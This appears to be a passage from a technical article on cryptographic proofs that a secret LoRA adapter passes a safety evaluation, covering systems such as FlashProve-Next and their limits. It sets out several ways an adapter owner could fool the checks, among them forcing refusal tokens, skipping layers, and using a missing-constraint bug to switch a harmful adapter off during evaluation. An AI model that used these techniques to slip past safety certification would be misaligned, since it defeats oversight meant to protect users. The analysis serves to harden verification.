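The faster method gives a weaker guarantee. Anchuri and colleagues give a formal argument only for a provider who runs a different model and commits honestly to that model's values. They also tried to forge the values for Llama-2-7B by numerical optimization, and all of the roughly 3.5 million paths they tested showed a clear mismatch. They leave open whether the method can stop a provider who cheats in arbitrary ways.

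An owner may need to falsify very little to make a model refuse. As in a joint computation, the owner could compute everything correctly but raise the score of the word that opens a refusal. This changes one of the 32,000 scores for Llama 2's vocabulary, so a random path has only a 1 in 32,000 chance of starting there. The client could always check the winning word's score, but the owner could then alter a few of the 4,096 values in the layer before it. Anchuri and colleagues acknowledge that if an owner changes one of a layer's N values, a single path finds the change with probability 1/N. For N = 4,096, the client would need about 12,300 paths to find the change 95% of the time.

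The threshold for a mismatch must also be high enough to allow for floating-point differences between honest runs but low enough to separate the two models. Llama-2-7B and its chat version differ in all their weight matrices, by about 5% of the matrix's norm on average. Two adapters for the same base model could be much closer.

The protocol isn't zero-knowledge either. Each check reveals one row of W′, which contains all the weights that lead into one value. Anyone who knows W can subtract the matching row to get a row of BA. For a rank-16 adapter, 16 independent rows reveal every input pattern the adapter responds to. Anchuri and colleagues discuss ways to add zero knowledge, which a secret adapter would need.

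They also describe a version with two competing servers, at least one of which must be honest. When the servers disagree, the client narrows the dispute to a single step, in a number of rounds that grows logarithmically with the model's size. An adapter's owner would have to give the adapter to a second server to use this version.

### What FlashProve-Next tolerates

Song's unreviewed preprint gives an explicit bound for any cheating strategy. Its default tolerance for bad items, just under half, applies separately to the computation for the prompt, the computation for the reply, and the reply's tokens. A token is bad if it breaks the sampling rule.

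If half of a group is bad, each random sample misses the problem with probability 1/2, so 105 samples all miss it with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵. Song allows for a cheater who retries 2⁶⁴ times in private, which raises the overall risk to at most 2⁻⁴¹, or about one in two trillion. The default is 315 samples, with 105 for each of the two groups of computation and 105 for the one group of tokens.

Sampled proofs must guard against a cheat who retries until the sample is favourable. Song reports that a cheat could search for such a sample in 12.5 milliseconds in another system, by Lim and Yong, which therefore needs random numbers from an outside source. FlashProve-Next can also use an outside source, which reduces the number of samples to 153.

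The tolerance for tokens that break the sampling rule is a serious problem for a safety test. In a 100-token reply, up to 49 can break it without any guarantee of detection. An owner could replace the first few words with the start of a refusal, and the adapter would probably continue the refusal without breaking the rule. Song excludes small changes to the output from the guarantee.

Lowering the threshold enough to catch one bad token in 100, with the same protection against retries, would require about 7,200 samples. It would be simpler to check all 100 tokens, as Sable does.

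Song's tests also show how a cheat can exploit the way a system counts errors. In one test, the cheat skipped every other layer of a small Qwen model, which saved 38% of the computation, and reported zeros as the inputs to the skipped operations. Any matrix times zero is zero, so nearly all individual checks passed, and the measured share of bad computation was only 0.011%. Song changed the rule so that an operation also counts as bad if an operation shortly before it is bad, which exposes the cheat.

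A more elaborate version of the attack still goes undetected. Song estimates that a cheat who zeroes the prompt's values above an early layer could save about 70% of the work of processing the prompt, while the measured bad share stays near 4%. Song considers this attack too exotic to be worth preventing. The attack might also ruin the replies, but nobody has measured that.

### When the proof system is wrong

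A programming error can let an adapter's owner prove a false statement. *SoK* (2024), a survey of security flaws in zkSNARKs, finds that the most common flaw in zero-knowledge circuits is a missing constraint, which lets the prover choose a value that the equations should fix.

An adapted layer computes Wx + sBAx, where s is LoRA's scaling factor. Suppose the programmer leaves the equation that sets s to its public value out of the proof system. The owner of a harmful adapter can then use s = 0 throughout the safety evaluation. This switches the adapter off, so the proof covers the base model's refusals, even though A and B match the published commitment. Tests with honest provers would not reveal the mistake, because an honest prover uses the correct s.

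Some systems let developers write an ordinary program instead of a circuit and then prove that the program ran. This avoids many mistakes of that kind, but the proof shows only that the program ran as written, including any bugs. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) gives a short program that reads two secret 32-bit numbers and publishes their sum. If the published sum is 5, the secret numbers could be 2 and 3, or 6 and 4,294,967,295, because 32-bit arithmetic wraps around at 4,294,967,296. A norm check with the same wraparound would accept some enormous drifts, a problem that RoFL's range proofs prevent.

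Even a correct circuit or program depends on the software underneath it. *SoK* warns that errors in compilers and proof systems can undermine major zkSNARKs. It also finds that tools for detecting errors struggle with large circuits and often support only certain programming languages or kinds of flaw.

The theory behind a proof system can also be flawed. In 2025, Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov showed that some proof systems that replace the verifier's random questions with the output of a hash function can accept proofs of false statements about specially designed computations.

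Developers can reduce the risk of errors in the mathematics with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Solberg reports that FlashProve's developers used Lean to prove that its protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge, but only tested the C++ and CUDA programs that run it. According to Song, FlashProve reaches its published speed by batching requests, and the Lean proofs don't yet cover zero knowledge for batches. FlashProve-Next has 696 machine-checked definitions and theorems, but none of them shows that its circuit-building code produces the constraints the theorems assume.

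Attacking the system can find some of the remaining errors. Song wrote provers that skipped layers, used altered weights or changed the visible reply, and the verifier rejected them all. But Song also designed the system, and could easily have overlooked the same thing in the design and the attacks.

When someone finds an error, the verifier can't inspect old certificates for signs of abuse, because a zero-knowledge proof hides the values that would reveal it. The developer should record which version of the software produced each certificate, so that it can ask owners to prove the same statements about the same commitments again with the corrected version. Honest owners can do this if they kept their weights and the random string.

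### What repeated proofs reveal

A sound proof system can still leak the adapter, for example when it uses the same commitment for several proofs. Suppose a system encodes two secret weights, 3 and 7, as the line 3 + 7X, and each proof reveals one point on the line. The first proof reveals 17 at X = 2, which fits many pairs of weights. The second reveals 38 at X = 5. The slope is (38 − 17)/3 = 7, so the verifier can work out both weights.

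Adding a random term, such as 9X², raises the number of points needed from two to three. More random terms allow more proofs, so a hiding commitment like FlashProve's supports only a limited number of them. Song avoids this limit by checking the points inside another zero-knowledge proof, so the verifier never sees them.

Each proof also needs new random numbers to mask its values, just as the parties in a joint computation need a new triple for each multiplication. Song therefore warns against restoring old masks from a saved copy of the system, which a phone could do by accident if it crashed halfway through a proof and recovered from a backup.

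### Time, length and failed proofs

Proving time can reveal information when it depends on the secret data. Suppose a refusal takes 30 tokens and a full answer takes 300. An adapter that refuses all 500 prompts in a test produces 15,000 tokens in total. If the total is 15,810, three replies were probably full answers. An observer might estimate this total from the proving time or proof size, even though the replies are secret.

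The owner can prevent this by padding every reply to the same length, but padding to 300 tokens would mean proving 150,000 tokens instead of 15,000. FlashProve-Next pads its proofs to a fixed size and releases them at fixed times.

A failure to produce a proof can also leak private information. Some systems can't prove an honest computation if an internal value falls outside the expected range. An adapter trained on someone's medical messages might produce such values mainly on medical prompts. Anyone who could send prompts and see which proofs failed might guess what the training data were about.

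Song calculates that even a failure rate of about one in a million gives an attacker who sends about a million requests a substantial chance of distinguishing between two hidden computations. FlashProve-Next is therefore meant to accept every honest computation. This depends on the processor's rounding errors staying within stated limits, but in Song's tests a default setting in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, caused errors that exceeded them. On one small Qwen model, 2,268 of 3,024 tested rows were outside the limits, some by a factor of 31. The setting has to be off for the guarantee to hold.

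A developer could learn more than intended from closeness proofs by asking an owner to prove several limits. If the owner proves that the norm is below 4 but can't prove that it is below 2, the norm is probably between 2 and 4. Ten such requests would narrow the norm to about a thousandth of the original range. The developer should fix one limit in advance and apply it to every owner.

### What a published norm or score reveals

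Publishing an exact norm would be worse, because two platforms that see the same long number can tell they are dealing with the same adapter, even if the owner uses different names and commitments. A new number also shows that the owner has retrained the adapter.

Publishing an adapter's exact norm can expose training data. Suppose the approved training recipe uses whole-number arithmetic and a public random seed, so that the same data always produce the same adapter. Suppose also that a stranger knows all 405 records in an owner's film history except the tag on one film. If there are 50 possible tags, the stranger can run the recipe once with each tag and see which result has the published norm. The random string in the commitment is meant to prevent people from checking guesses, but the exact norm lets them do so anyway.

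A safety score reveals less than a squared norm. The number of unsafe replies out of 500 has 501 possible values, so it reveals at most 9 bits, while the squared norm for one adapted matrix can reveal up to about 60. But even a few bits can be sensitive. If an owner publishes a very low loss on texts about one illness, others may conclude that the owner's messages were about that illness. For both norms and scores, it is safer to prove only that the value is within the common limit.
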